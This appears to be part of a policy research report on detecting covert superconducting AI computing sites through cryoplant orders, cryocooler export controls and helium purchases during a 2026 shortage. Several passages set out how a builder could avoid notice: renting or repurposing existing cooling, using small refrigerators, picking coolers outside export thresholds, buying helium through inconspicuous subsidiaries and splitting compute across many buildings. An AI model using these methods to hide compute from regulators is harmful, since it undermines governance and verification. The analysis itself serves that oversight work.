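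China has been developing its own supply of cryoplants. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced that one of its institutes had completed a helium refrigerator with 2.5 kW of cooling at 4.5 K. That is about a fourteenth of the Brisbane plant's capacity, but a buyer could install several, and Chinese engineers have had five years to build larger ones. If a Chinese state laboratory bought its plant from a domestic supplier, the purchase would not appear in the order books of Linde or Air Liquide.

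### What a supplier would know

Elsewhere, a buyer would have trouble keeping a large plant secret from the company that makes it. The supplier needs a delivery address and has to know how much cooling the customer needs at each temperature, from which it can work out the plant's electricity and water use. In Chicago, Linde's staff are to install and commission the equipment, so they will work inside the building. When PsiQuantum moved its Australian project to Petrie, Linde would have needed to know about the move, regardless of what the old planning documents said.

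Companies can learn about a project from its request for proposals, even if they do not win the contract. IQMP issued its request more than a year before construction began in Chicago. Because so few manufacturers are qualified, a buyer who wants competing bids has to describe the project to much of the industry. If the buyer went to a single supplier instead, fewer people would know about the project, but the price would probably be higher.

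Governments could obtain this information in several ways. Linde Kryotechnik, which won the Chicago contract, is in Switzerland, so the Swiss authorities could learn of a foreign sale from customs and export records. Intelligence agencies could recruit employees or intercept communications. An arms-control agreement could require manufacturers to report their sales, in line with Baker and colleagues' recommendation to use supplier information.

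A cryoplant order would give early warning of a site. In Brisbane, Linde knew about the order about 18 months before the groundbreaking and almost three years before the planned delivery. These lead times would apply only roughly to an AI site, because a customer could pay for faster work or buy a smaller plant. Even so, the customer would be very unlikely to get tens of kilowatts of cooling within a few months.

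Cryogenic engineers are also scarce. Ben Hansen, head of Fermilab's cryogenics division, said in the Chicago Quantum Exchange's *Staying cool* that only a few universities teach the subject and that engineers learn much of it on the job at places like national laboratories. Fermilab is already contributing its expertise to the Chicago park. If an organization recruited a team of helium engineers, their former colleagues might therefore notice, though job moves are much weaker evidence than an order for a plant.

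### Ways to get cooling without a new order

A computing company may not need to buy a cryoplant. The National Quantum Facility plans to lease access to its cooling, and UKRI specified that its plant at Daresbury Laboratory in England should serve multiple users. A small superconducting AI project could rent cooling at such a facility, and the cryoplant supplier's records would list only the host.

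Existing plants can also be repurposed. SQMS Center's *Large-Scale Cryogenics* lists a 625-watt plant at Fermilab that previously cooled a particle detector and is now available for work on quantum computing. It would support the equivalent of only about 4 MW of GPUs under the assumptions used for Brisbane. Larger plants become available less often, but a government that operates accelerators could reassign one without buying anything.

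PsiQuantum has already used a cryoplant that someone else bought for physics research. It arranged to install some of its quantum modules at SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, where the cryoplant for an X-ray laser can provide kilowatts of cooling. An outsider looking at SLAC's compressors could not tell whether the helium was cooling accelerator equipment or a computer.

An analyst who obtained Linde's contract for a new plant but did not recognize the buyer would face the same uncertainty. A plant supplying 36 kW at 4.5 K could serve a photonic quantum computer, a superconducting AI system or an accelerator. Helium pipes leading to many identical cabinets would suggest computing, but not necessarily AI, because PsiQuantum also plans to use cabinets. To identify an AI site, the analyst would need information about the chips or their intended users.

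Quantum computing could also make cryoplant orders more common. In *There and Back Again*, Hansen and Tatkowski consider a system of 100 dilution refrigerators, each with two cryocoolers for its warmer stages. Together the cryocoolers would draw 2.6 MW, and replacing them with one central helium plant would save more than 2 MW. If companies with superconducting qubits install central plants, a cryoplant order will be weaker evidence of an AI project than it is today.

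### How much depends on PsiQuantum's openness

PsiQuantum had strong reasons to publicize both projects. The Australian and Queensland governments offered A$940 million in support, and by February 2026 Illinois had committed roughly $700 million to the Chicago park. Politicians who spend that much want voters to know about it. The company has also been raising money from private investors, who want to see progress.

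Both projects were public, but they left very different records. In Chicago, a state university's company bought the plants, so anyone can read the price, the payment dates and the supplier's name. In Brisbane, PsiQuantum placed the order itself. The contract became widely known only when the companies chose to announce it, and the plant's capacity is known from a conference talk by Linde's engineers. A company that used its own money and asked Linde for confidentiality could have kept all of this from the public, though Linde would still have known it.

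Private financing was harder to trace in Chicago too. Huang reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the project, that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital paid for the land and construction of PsiQuantum's $200 million building. The park's public board also sometimes meets in private. In December 2025 it spent about an hour in a closed session on security, and the published minutes omit what members discussed.

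## Small cryocoolers in ordinary data halls: cooling without a plant

PsiQuantum's computers need industrial cooling plants, but many superconducting quantum computers sit in ordinary rooms and use small cryocoolers. If a superconducting AI computer could be cooled the same way, an observer would have no gas tanks to look for and no cryoplant order to trace. However, small coolers are much less efficient than large plants, and how much that matters depends on how much heat the computer gives off.

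### Quantum computers in existing buildings

*First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources* (Mansfield, Echavarria and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-qubit superconducting computer that the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich installed in its existing facilities. The machine is 4.5 meters long, 1.3 meters wide and 2.9 meters tall, close to the size of a row of supercomputer cabinets. Its power use peaks at 30 kilowatts while it cools down, whereas a single cabinet of a conventional Cray EX4000 supercomputer can draw about 140 kilowatts.

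The computer needs cooling water at 15 to 25 °C. Many supercomputer racks can use water at 45 °C, but an ordinary chiller can easily supply the colder water. The parts arrived in wooden crates and had to fit through doors and hallways 90 centimeters wide. In normal operation, the only regular physical task is adding about ten liters of liquid nitrogen a week.

Finding a quiet room took more care, though an outsider would not notice the work. The manufacturer's engineers measured vibration, sound and magnetic fields, because trams, air-conditioning chillers and loud music have all disturbed such machines.

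Some commercial data centers also have quantum computers. The British company Oxford Quantum Circuits has one in a New York data center, in a refrigerator whose two pulse-tube cryocoolers together provide several watts of cooling at 4 K. In a press release from the refrigerator's maker, Oxford Instruments (2025), Oxford Quantum Circuits' technology chief said that the data center needed no modification or additional cooling. The press release is publicity for the supplier, but the claim is consistent with the experience near Munich.

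Newer machines are bigger but still fit indoors. In August, IBM (2026) announced that it had joined two cryogenic modules and cooled them as a single unit. Together they are just over 2.4 meters tall and 2.4 meters wide, according to Refindustry's *IBM Connects Modular Cryogenic Systems for Quantum Computing* (2026), and they reached 4 K in less than five days. IBM compares each module to about three kitchen refrigerators, and nothing about a pair would show on the outside of a building. The modules are boxes instead of the usual cylinders, so the company can place them side by side and eventually link hundreds of chips.

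Superconducting quantum computers are invisible at 30 kilowatts, but a very large one could need as much power as a large AI data center. Parker and Vermeer (2023), in *Estimating the Energy Requirements to Operate a Cryptanalytically Relevant Quantum Computer*, calculated that a superconducting machine able to break widely used encryption would need about 125 MW. They extrapolated from existing computers at roughly 6 watts per qubit, and they call the result extremely rough. Better refrigeration could lower the power requirement considerably.

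### How a pulse-tube cryocooler works

A pulse-tube cryocooler has a compressor, often about the size of a washing machine, and a cold head that reaches into the computer's insulated vessel. Hoses up to 20 meters long connect the two, so the compressor can stand in another room. Helium goes through the same cycle once or twice a second:

1. The compressor squeezes helium at room temperature, and water or a fan removes the heat.
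2. A rotating valve lets the high-pressure helium into the cold head. It passes through the regenerator, a tube packed with metal mesh or small grains, leaves most of its heat in the packing and comes out cold.
3. The helium enters the pulse tube, which is empty apart from gas, and compresses the gas already there. Some of that gas escapes through a narrow opening at the far end, where it gives up heat near room temperature.
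4. The valve switches to low pressure. The helium in the tube expands and becomes colder than when it entered. On its way out it absorbs heat from the computer, and then the heat it left in the packing.

The cooler's first stage reaches about 45 K, and the second stage cools from there to 4 K. The older Gifford-McMahon type works on a similar cycle but has a moving piston in the cold head. A pulse tube has no moving parts there and vibrates less, so designers of quantum computers prefer it.

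Both types waste most of their power. At a few kelvins, the packing in the regenerator can store very little heat compared with the helium flowing through it, so some of the helium arrives too warm. The valve also lets gas drop from high to low pressure without doing useful work, whereas in a cryoplant the expanding gas drives turbines. A small machine has no room for the ten turbines and ten heat exchangers of an LHC plant.

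Hao, Zerkle and colleagues (2023) demonstrated part of the waste in *Development of a 5 W/4.2 K two-stage pulse tube cryocooler*. They attached an extra load partway along the regenerator of an experimental cooler and used previously unused cooling capacity to remove 3.8 watts at 10 K, without losing any cooling at 4.2 K.

*Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016) puts the efficiency of a 1.5-watt pulse tube at about 2 percent of the Carnot limit, compared with about 20 percent for Linde's largest helium liquefiers. In *Energy use in quantum data centers*, Martin, Hughes and colleagues found that large systems reach 12 to 18 percent of the Carnot limit and chip-sized coolers about 1 percent.

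### Eight thousand coolers

Bluefors' *PT420 Pulse Tube Cryocooler*, a data sheet from one of the main manufacturers, lists 2.0 watts of cooling at 4.2 K for 11.4 to 12.5 kilowatts of electricity, depending on the frequency of the local power supply. Snowcap's claimed 25-fold gain would allow a replacement for a 100 MW GPU site to produce up to 16 kilowatts of heat at about 4 K. To remove it with these coolers, the owner would need:

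16,000 W / 2 W = 8,000 coolers

8,000 × 12 kW = 96 MW

The site would have no saving over GPUs. It would need a substation and cooling towers like those of the data center it replaced, and satellites could detect it in the same way. The compressors alone would cover about 3,000 square meters if they stood on the floor without gaps.

The coolers would also wear out. According to *Review of Refrigeration Methods* (2020), manufacturers of most commercial ground-based cryocoolers aim for a lifetime of 2 to 5 years, so the owner would have to replace or overhaul 1,600 to 4,000 coolers a year.

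Other models differ in efficiency. The smaller machine in Bluefors' *PT405 Pulse Tube Cryocooler* needs about 1.6 times as much power per watt of cooling as the PT420. Among the pulse tubes compared, the one in Bluefors' *PT425 Pulse Tube Cryocooler* is the most efficient, and the one in Bluefors' *PT450 Pulse Tube Cryocooler* is the most powerful. A Gifford-McMahon cooler from the Japanese company Sumitomo is more efficient than all of them, providing 2.0 watts of cooling for as little as 7.5 kilowatts, according to Lei, Dunn and colleagues in *SHI’s Two-Stage 4 K GM Cryocoolers*.

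The table compares these machines with two Air Liquide refrigerators and an LHC plant. The Bluefors figures are for a 50 Hz power supply, and the company's coolers draw 8 to 11 percent more power at 60 Hz. The small coolers are rated at 4.2 K and the others at 4.5 K, which makes little difference here.

| Machine | Cooling | Electricity | Specific power (W/W) | Number for 16 kW | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
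| Bluefors PT405 | 0.5 W | 4.5 kW | 9,000 | 32,000 | 144 MW |
| Bluefors PT420 | 2.0 W | 11.4 kW | 5,700 | 8,000 | 91 MW |
| Bluefors PT450 | 5.0 W | 25 kW | 5,000 | 3,200 | 80 MW |
| Bluefors PT425 | 2.7 W | 12 kW | 4,400 | 5,900 | 71 MW |
| Sumitomo RDE-418D4 | 2.0 W | 7.5 kW | 3,750 | 8,000 | 60 MW |
| Air Liquide HELIAL, smallest | 100 W | 45 kW | 450 | 160 | 7.2 MW |
| Air Liquide HELIAL, largest | 1 kW | 315 kW | 315 | 16 | 5.0 MW |
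| LHC plant | 18 kW | 4.5 MW | 250 | 1 | 4.0 MW |

Some publications rate pulse tubes much more favorably. Hansen and Tatkowski give about 1,700 W/W for the PT425 because they also count its 55 watts of cooling at 45 K, which their method treats as equivalent to almost 5 watts at 4.5 K. *Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2025) gives an even better ratio, 1,500 W/W, and attributes it to the coldest stage alone. None of the data sheets supports that ratio, which would require a 12-kilowatt cooler to remove 8 watts at 4 K.

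The extra cooling at 45 K would be useful in a superconducting computer, which might have memory at 77 K, but it would not make the small coolers economical. The 5,900 coolers would supply about 325 kW of cooling at 45 K. A cryoplant could provide that much cooling at 77 K using less than 2 MW, based on Hansen and Tatkowski's figure of about 5 W of input power per watt of cooling.

A lower heat load would help more. imec's design implies about 6 kW at 4 K for the same computing, rather than 16 kW. The owner could remove that heat with 2,200 PT425 coolers, which would together draw 27 MW. The owner would keep about three-quarters of the saving over GPUs, but the site would still draw well over the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable.

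### The room-sized refrigerator

Laboratories buy helium refrigerators from a catalog in sizes between a cryocooler and an LHC plant. Air Liquide's *HELIAL refrigerators* (2026) lists 100 watts to 1 kilowatt of cooling at 4.5 K, and Linde Kryotechnik's *LR-Series* covers 100 to 2,500 watts. These machines use smaller versions of a large plant's screw compressors, oil filters and turbines, and they reach most of its efficiency at a few hundred watts.

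An owner with a 16-kilowatt load could therefore buy sixteen of the largest HELIAL machines instead of one big plant and use about 1 MW more power. The extra power could be worth it to an owner who wanted to avoid attention. Air Liquide's *HELIAL liquefiers* (2026) gives maximum dimensions for a related range with the same compressor power. The largest compressor unit is 3.7 meters long and 2.1 meters wide, and the cold box is 3.7 meters tall. With its oil removal unit, each machine would occupy about 16 square meters, plus room to walk around it. Sixteen of them would fit in a medium-sized warehouse.

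They would still leave some signs outside. A HELIAL system can include a tank of helium gas, and sixteen systems might need several tanks or one large one. An owner could put the tanks indoors, but that would take a bigger building.

A single machine is harder to spot and, if imec is right, powerful enough to matter. Imec's shoebox-sized computer would match about 20,000 H100s and give off 1 kW at 4 K, the most that the largest HELIAL can remove. The refrigerator would draw 315 kW, whereas GPUs as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would need about 17 MW. If the junctions used five times as much energy, as Mustafa and Köse's figure suggests, the owner would need five refrigerators and 1.6 MW. Memory and room-temperature equipment would add to the power draw in either case. Even so, such a site could stay far below the power level at which satellites reliably find data centers, and have only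 a helium tank and some ordinary cooling equipment outside.

The supplier would still know about the refrigerator. Air Liquide offers to install it, train the staff and monitor it remotely in real time, though a secretive buyer would probably decline the monitoring. But an order for one refrigerator would stand out less than one for a plant like PsiQuantum's, because Air Liquide lists particle accelerators, fusion experiments, neutron sources and space simulation chambers among its uses.

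The smallest HELIAL refrigerator would use less electricity than PT425 cryocoolers at loads above roughly 10 watts, even if most of its capacity went unused. It draws 45 kilowatts, and the same power would run fewer than four PT425s, which together provide about 10 watts of cooling. Holmes and Van Sciver found a gap in the market at about this load. A 100-watt load would take 38 PT425s, which would draw about 456 kilowatts, ten times as much as the HELIAL.

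A company might still prefer 38 small coolers to one large refrigerator, despite the extra power they use, because it could repair one while the others kept running and because each is simpler to install. For a few tens of watts of cooling, an extra hundred kilowatts or so might be acceptable. For a kilowatt of cooling, the small coolers would use more than 4 MW of extra power, and few owners would choose that without a strong reason to avoid buying a larger machine.

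### imec's three racks

imec's statement that three server racks of commercial cryocoolers could do the job makes sense for a load of tens of watts. A rack is typically about 60 centimeters wide, 1.2 meters deep and 2 meters tall. Roughly four PT425 compressors would fit in that space, so three racks could hold twelve, with 32 watts of cooling and 144 kilowatts of electricity use.

At the shoebox's projected efficiency, a 32-watt computer would perform about 650 petaFLOP/s, about as much as 650 H100s. This is within the range where imec expects the cooling to be worthwhile, so the claim is probably about a computer of this size.

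In a newsletter, fafi25 instead interprets the three racks as the refrigerator for the shoebox itself. They would then have to supply 1 kilowatt of cooling, which would take about 370 PT425 coolers, whose compressors would fill more than 90 racks. The largest HELIAL could supply that much cooling, but its main components would cover about seven times the floor area of three racks.

The smallest useful system might need only one cooler. If imec's projection held, a 5-watt computer would match about 100 H100s, and a single PT450 could cool it using 25 kilowatts. The GPUs would use about 85 kilowatts at Colossus 2's efficiency. But the cooler would have little capacity left for other heat. Martin and colleagues estimate that one coaxial cable from room temperature lets in about a milliwatt of heat, so a thousand of them would take up a fifth of the cooler's capacity.

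A machine like that could stand in any data hall without changes to the building, like the quantum computer near Munich, but it would be too small to train a leading AI model. An owner could match 100,000 H100s by spreading a thousand of these machines over a hundred buildings, each with 250 kilowatts of cryocoolers, and no single building would stand out. But training one model across so many sites would be difficult, because connections between buildings are much slower than those inside a machine. The owner would also have to buy a thousand of the most powerful pulse tubes on the market.

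### Export rules on cryogenic coolers

The US government already watches some of these sales. In September 2024 the Commerce Department introduced export controls on quantum computers and related equipment, including a new category for cryogenic coolers called ECCN 3A904 (the letters stand for Export Control Classification Number). EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* (2024) gives two thresholds:

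- Systems that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at or below 0.1 K for more than 48 hours. This covers powerful dilution refrigerators.
- Two-stage pulse-tube cryocoolers that can stay below 4 K and provide at least 1.5 watts of cooling.

Exporting such equipment to any country requires a license unless an exception applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) creates an exception for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. When a license is required, officials normally approve applications for a group of mostly allied countries, deny those for countries such as China and Russia, and decide the rest case by case. The rule took effect on September 6, 2024, but exporters of quantum items to the mostly allied group had until November 5 to comply. The latest known amendment is a correction the bureau published in December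 2024.

The PT420, PT425 and PT450 exceed the second threshold, but the PT405 does not. An exporter of thousands of the larger coolers would have to tell the government who was buying them, unless the destination qualified for the exception. The most efficient small cooler in the comparison, Sumitomo's 2-watt machine, falls outside the category because it is a Gifford-McMahon cooler, not a pulse tube. Lei and colleagues developed it for medical scanners, so a small order would look like hospital equipment. Its extra vibration is a drawback for qubits, but a superconducting AI computer might tolerate it.

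Helium refrigerators for 4.5 K, from the smallest HELIAL to PsiQuantum's plant in Brisbane, also fall outside both thresholds because they do not reach 0.1 K and are not pulse tubes. Separate nuclear controls do apply to some large helium refrigerators because tritium facilities use them. But 3A904 is aimed at quantum computing and does not cover the machines that would make the most sense for a large superconducting AI site. A government that wanted early warning of such a site would have to add a threshold for cooling power near 4.5 K, and controlling machines of 100 watts or more would affect every laboratory that buys a helium refrigerator.

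## The 2026 helium shortage: what purchases and deliveries would reveal

Every refrigerator that reaches 4 K needs helium. In March 2026, a war in the Persian Gulf cut off almost a third of global supply, causing a shortage, and governments and suppliers began watching helium more closely. That scrutiny could make it harder to fill a cryoplant unnoticed, depending on how much helium the plant needs and who sells it.

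### From gas field to user

Radioactive decay in rock produces helium, which collects in the same underground traps as natural gas. Most producers extract it by cooling the natural gas until everything else turns liquid, since helium has the lowest boiling point of any substance. Some smaller plants use membranes or absorbent materials and sell the helium as a gas. In *Helium* (2026), a yearbook chapter for the US Geological Survey (USGS), Robert Goodin counts 22 private helium plants operating in the United States in 2023.

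Suppliers usually ship helium long distances as a liquid, which takes up about 1/740 of the volume of the gas. The containers are vacuum-insulated, but a little heat still gets in. *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) reports that a container can hold its helium for 35 to 48 days before the liquid warms up and gas starts to escape through the pressure valves. Each container costs about $1 million, roughly three times the value of the 4.5 tonnes of helium inside at 2025 prices, so companies keep few spares and have good reason to track each one.

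Most users never receive one of these containers. According to Goodin, semitrailers in the US take the liquid to distribution centers, where distributors turn some of it back into gas and compress it into trailers and cylinders. They sell the rest as bulk liquid or repackage it in dewars, which are smaller vacuum-insulated vessels.

A cryoplant's owner could use any of these forms, because the plant liquefies its own helium. Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026) repeats stories from earlier shortages about researchers who bought gas from a welder and had it liquefied to save a magnet. A computing site could do the same on a larger scale.

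### The first fill and the yearly top-up

A closed helium system needs one large purchase at the start and small ones afterward. The LHC and its detectors, with their 130 tonnes, show how large the first purchase can be. Goodin's *Helium and Rare Gases*, the USGS data sheet for 2026, gives a conversion that works out at 0.169 kilograms per cubic meter of gas, world production of 190 million m³ in 2025, and a base price of about $12 per cubic meter:

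130,000 kg / 0.169 kg per m³ ≈ 770,000 m³

770,000 m³ / 190,000,000 m³ ≈ 0.4% of a year's production

770,000 m³ × $12 ≈ $9.2 million

130 tonnes / 4.5 tonnes ≈ 29 containers

A computing site would need far less. Nobody has published the helium inventory of a superconducting computer, but CERN's equipment allows a rough estimate. Two gas tanks like those at its smaller plants hold 1.6 tonnes. That amount seems reasonable for a computing site, since CERN's breakdown put about 10 tonnes in the LHC's eight plants and their storage, or 1.25 tonnes per plant. The computer might also sit in liquid helium. The JASON panel thought that a petabyte of superconducting memory could fit into about 10 cubic meters, which would hold 1.25 tonnes of liquid helium. Together, the tanks and the liquid would contain about 3 tonnes, or two-thirds of a container.

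The amount of helium the site would need to replace each year is harder to estimate. If losses are proportional to the amount of helium in the system, the site would lose about 240 kilograms a year at CERN's 2022 rate of 8 percent. If they depend more on the number of compressors, valves and seals, the site might lose as much as one LHC plant's share of CERN's yearly losses, about 1.4 tonnes.

The table compares these amounts with those for the LHC, a site with nine plants, and a laboratory magnet. A superconducting replacement for 1 GW of GPUs would need roughly nine plants if Snowcap's 25-fold gain were real. The magnet is part of a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) machine, which chemists use to study molecules. According to Physics Today, the University of Connecticut's medical center needs about 2,000 liters of liquid helium, or 250 kilograms, to cool the secondhand machine it acquired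 in February.

| Purchase | Helium (tonnes) | Share of 2025 world production | Value at $12 per m³ | Container loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fill of the LHC and its detectors | 130 | 0.4% | $9.2 million | 29 |
| First fill of a computing site with nine plants | 27 | 0.08% | $1.9 million | 6 |
| First fill of a computing site with one plant | 3 | 0.009% | $210,000 | 0.7 |
| Yearly top-up for one plant | 0.24 to 1.4 | Less than 0.005% | $17,000 to $100,000 | 0.05 to 0.3 |
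| Cooling one NMR magnet | 0.25 | 0.0008% | $18,000 | 0.06 |

At the low end, a site that replaced a 100 MW GPU data center would need about as much helium each year as it takes to cool one used laboratory magnet. An ordinary 50-liter gas cylinder holds about 1.5 kilograms of helium, so three cylinders a week would be enough. A welding shop might use that many, and the site would not need tanker deliveries.

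The first fill is more noticeable, but an owner could spread it out. Three tonnes over a year is less than 60 kilograms a week, or about 460 liters of liquid, which would fit into a few dewars. However, small deliveries can cost more than three times the base price. Physics Today reports that the gas company Messer was charging Northwestern University more than $31.70 per liter early in the war, while the base price of $12 per cubic meter works out at about $9 per liter of liquid. Even at the university's price, 3 tonnes would cost only about $760,000, compared with $77 million for the two cryoplants for Chicago.

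### Among hospitals, chip factories and balloons

These amounts are tiny compared with what other users buy. Goodin estimates US consumption in 2025 at 51 million m³ and breaks it down by use. The last column shows how long each group takes to use 3 tonnes.

| Use in the United States | Share | Million m³ in 2025 | Time to use 3 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, engineering and specialty gases | 22% | 11.2 | 14 hours |
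| Semiconductors, fiber optics and controlled atmospheres | 17% | 8.7 | 18 hours |
| Lifting gas | 17% | 8.7 | 18 hours |
| Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) | 15% | 7.7 | 20 hours |
| Aerospace | 9% | 4.6 | 34 hours |
| Welding | 8% | 4.1 | 38 hours |

American balloons and airships use more helium in a day than a one-plant site needs for its first fill. The first fill for nine plants would equal about a week of that use.

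Some of these users would also buy helium in patterns similar to a cryoplant's. Hospitals need it for the superconducting magnets in MRI scanners, and a company that makes or services the magnets might buy several tonnes of liquid at a time. Chip factories continuously blow helium over the backs of silicon wafers to cool them during etching, so their purchases look less like a cryoplant's, but the amounts are much larger. *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) cites an estimate that chipmaking accounts for 10 to 15 percent of world demand. That is more than 3,000 tonnes a year.

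The buyer's identity would be more informative than the amount, because ordinary GPU data centers don't routinely need helium. An order for a few hundred kilograms would be unusual from a data center company but not from a hospital or university. An owner who wanted to avoid notice could buy through a subsidiary with an inconspicuous name, or put the computer on the campus of a laboratory that already receives helium.

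### What trade statistics can show

Analysts often use customs data to follow sensitive goods, but the data for helium are coarse. The tariff line in Goodin's data sheet covers all rare gases except argon, including helium, neon, krypton and xenon. A chip factory's neon could appear in the same total as a cryoplant's helium.

The United States does publish helium-only figures. Goodin reports exports of 33.2 million m³ in 2023, worth $453 million, and breaks them down by destination. Three tonnes would be about 0.05 percent of that, much too little to notice in the total.

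A purchase would be easier to detect in a small importer's trade figures. Australia lost its only domestic source of helium in late 2023, when a plant in Darwin ran out of gas to process. Australia and New Zealand together received less than 1 percent of US helium exports that year, or less than 56 tonnes. A 3-tonne purchase from the United States would have increased that amount by at least 5 percent, and a nine-plant site would have increased it by about half. PsiQuantum's plant near Brisbane will probably have to import its helium. An analyst would know roughly when the first fill was due and could check whether it is visible in the monthly figures.

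Even a clear increase in helium imports would point only to a distributor. Companies such as Linde, Air Liquide, Air Products and Messer buy helium from producers and resell it to thousands of customers, and import records do not show which customer gets it. A site in the United States could also buy American helium, which would not appear in import records.

Helium's route can also obscure its origin. Canada has no plant that can liquefy helium, as Krugel explains, so producers there truck it to the United States for processing, and it may then appear as an American export. China supplied 5 percent of US helium imports between 2021 and 2024, according to Goodin, but it produces little helium and imports much more than it sells, so some of that supply probably came from other countries.

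Official statistics on the domestic market are no better for finding buyers. USGS bases its US production figures on a voluntary survey of producers, which is good enough for measuring supply. In 2023, 9 of the 11 companies that sold purified helium took part, and they accounted for 95 percent of sales.

An American rule once made government helium purchases somewhat easier to measure. Refiners that sold helium to federal agencies or their contractors had to buy an equal amount of crude helium from the government's reserve in Texas, so the reserve's sales totals gave a rough idea of how much the agencies were using. There were no such sales in 2023, and the government repealed the rules that October. If an American agency bought helium to fill a cryoplant today, there would be no matching sale from the reserve.

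The gas companies know much more than the statistics show. Linde and Air Liquide sell both helium and cryoplants, so a company that supplied both to the same buyer would learn how much gas the plant lost each year. If the buyer got its helium elsewhere, that supplier would still know it had an unusual new customer.

### From Ras Laffan to the US critical materials list

Before the war, helium was easy to get. Burgess's *Plentiful helium supply has changed market* describes gas companies struggling with expensive long-term contracts they had signed during the previous shortage.

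The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026. On March 2, after Iranian drone attacks, Qatar's state energy company stopped producing liquefied natural gas (LNG) at Ras Laffan, the world's largest LNG complex. Two days later it declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control kept it from fulfilling its contracts. Qatar extracts helium from the same gas, so three helium plants also stopped, and the world lost about 30 percent of its supply, according to China Economic Review's *China bans helium exports amid global shortage* (2026). More strikes followed on March 18 and 19. The company said the damage would take years to repair and reduce its annual helium exports by 14 percent.

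Most of the loss came from Qatar's LNG halt and from Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz, Qatar's only sea route to its customers. Zawya's *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain* quotes an analyst's estimate that the market was missing 5.2 million m³ a month, or almost 200 container loads. Helium consultant Phil Kornbluth told Chan that about 200 containers were also stuck in the Middle East. Producers elsewhere therefore had fewer to fill.

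The shortage took several weeks to reach users because helium was already on its way to them. By April 7, distributors were rationing, and some customers expected only half of their usual supply (Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026)). Russia, another large producer, restricted exports the same month. Linde told an imaging center at Massachusetts General Hospital that the center would receive no liquid helium for the time being.

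In June, a source cited in gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026) said the undamaged facilities could be back at full output within a month. But QatarEnergy paused the restart after an attack on one of its tankers near the strait (Pakistan Today's *Qatar Pauses LNG Output Revival After Hormuz Tanker Attack* (2026)). The next day, July 10, China banned helium exports with immediate effect (Xinhua's *China imposes temporary export ban on helium* (2026)). A ministry spokesman later said that China was a major importer that needed to secure its domestic supply and would adjust the controls as conditions changed (Xinhua's *China to adjust export controls on helium based on supply-demand changes* (2026)).

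Little improved in the autumn. Qatar's energy minister said in September that normal gas operations could resume within weeks of the strait reopening, though repairs to two damaged LNG units might take three years (Asian Oil and Gas' *QatarEnergy's LNG Expansion Faces Delays from Hormuz Crisis* (2026)). In mid-October, Qatar's LNG exports were still severely disrupted, according to Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026).

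On October 23 the US government designated helium a critical material. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Designates Helium as Critical Material to Strengthen American Manufacturing* (2026) gives helium's importance for semiconductors as the main reason. Export curbs by Russia and China were still limiting supply then (Euronews' *US designates helium as critical material as Europe faces supply squeeze* (2026)). Kornbluth said a few days later that the shortage would probably end as soon as the strait opened (Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026)). It had not opened by November 6, when Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that about 30 percent of world supply was still cut off.

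Prices are hard to follow because producers sell most helium under private long-term contracts. Spot prices, which apply to immediate purchases, doubled in the first weeks of the war and had tripled by October, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* (2026). But Kornbluth estimates that spot trading is normally only about 2 percent of the market. Customers with contracts saw smaller increases. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30 percent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

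High helium prices alone would not stop a superconducting AI project, which would have more trouble finding a supplier willing to deliver. One analyst told Zawya that prices could return to past peaks of more than $2,000 per thousand cubic feet, or about $72 per cubic meter. At that price, a 3-tonne fill would cost $1.3 million, roughly 3 percent of the average price of a Chicago cryoplant.

### Whether scarcity exposes a buyer

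Suppliers that ration helium by use need to know what each customer does with it. Kornbluth told Zawya that in a shortage medical scanners and rockets would probably get all the helium they needed and chipmakers perhaps 95 percent, while welders, divers and balloon sellers would face deeper cuts. A computing company that wanted high priority would have to explain its project or lie about it.

New customers have a further disadvantage because a distributor can offer existing customers half of their normal supply, but a buyer filling a cryoplant for the first time has no normal supply. That buyer might have to turn to the spot market, where its purchase would be more prominent. The spot market is about 2 percent of world production, or about 640 tonnes a year, so the 27 tonnes for a nine-plant site would be about 4 percent of it, but the 3 tonnes for a single plant would be only about 0.5 percent.

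The University of Connecticut's experience suggests that a site could have obtained a modest first fill of helium even at the worst point of the shortage. After its regular supplier declared force majeure, the university found another source for its 2,000 liters at twice the price. A one-plant computing site would need about twelve times as much, which it might be able to get through a few similar deals.

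Governments have also become more interested in helium, but they are mostly watching supply. The US designation makes more federal financing available to producers and brings closer monitoring, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). South Korea has put helium on a list of 14 chipmaking materials to monitor because of the war. Neither measure creates a register of buyers. If officials granted exceptions to China's ban, they would learn which foreign buyers were asking, but the ban does not help expose a site inside China. A Chinese state project could also draw on the national helium reserve that, according to DIGITIMES, the government is moving to build. Transfers from such a reserve would not appear in trade data.

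In a normal year, a company that bought much more helium than it used might attract a supplier's curiosity, but it would have stood out less in 2026, when stockpiling was an ordinary precaution. The Japanese supplier Iwatani keeps stocks in Japan and the United States, Air Liquide has a storage cavern in Europe, and a South Korean expert estimated that Samsung and SK Hynix had several months of inventory. Buyers were also approaching unfamiliar sellers. The head of Avanti Helium, a small Canadian developer, told Krugel that potential Chinese customers were calling for the first time in years.

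A shortage can also lead large users to discuss their helium supplies publicly. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, said on its website that it had three helium suppliers and that one had restricted its deliveries. SK Hynix told Reuters that its supply chain was diverse and its inventory sufficient. An analyst could use such statements to account for some large purchases, but companies that want to stay unnoticed do not have to make them.

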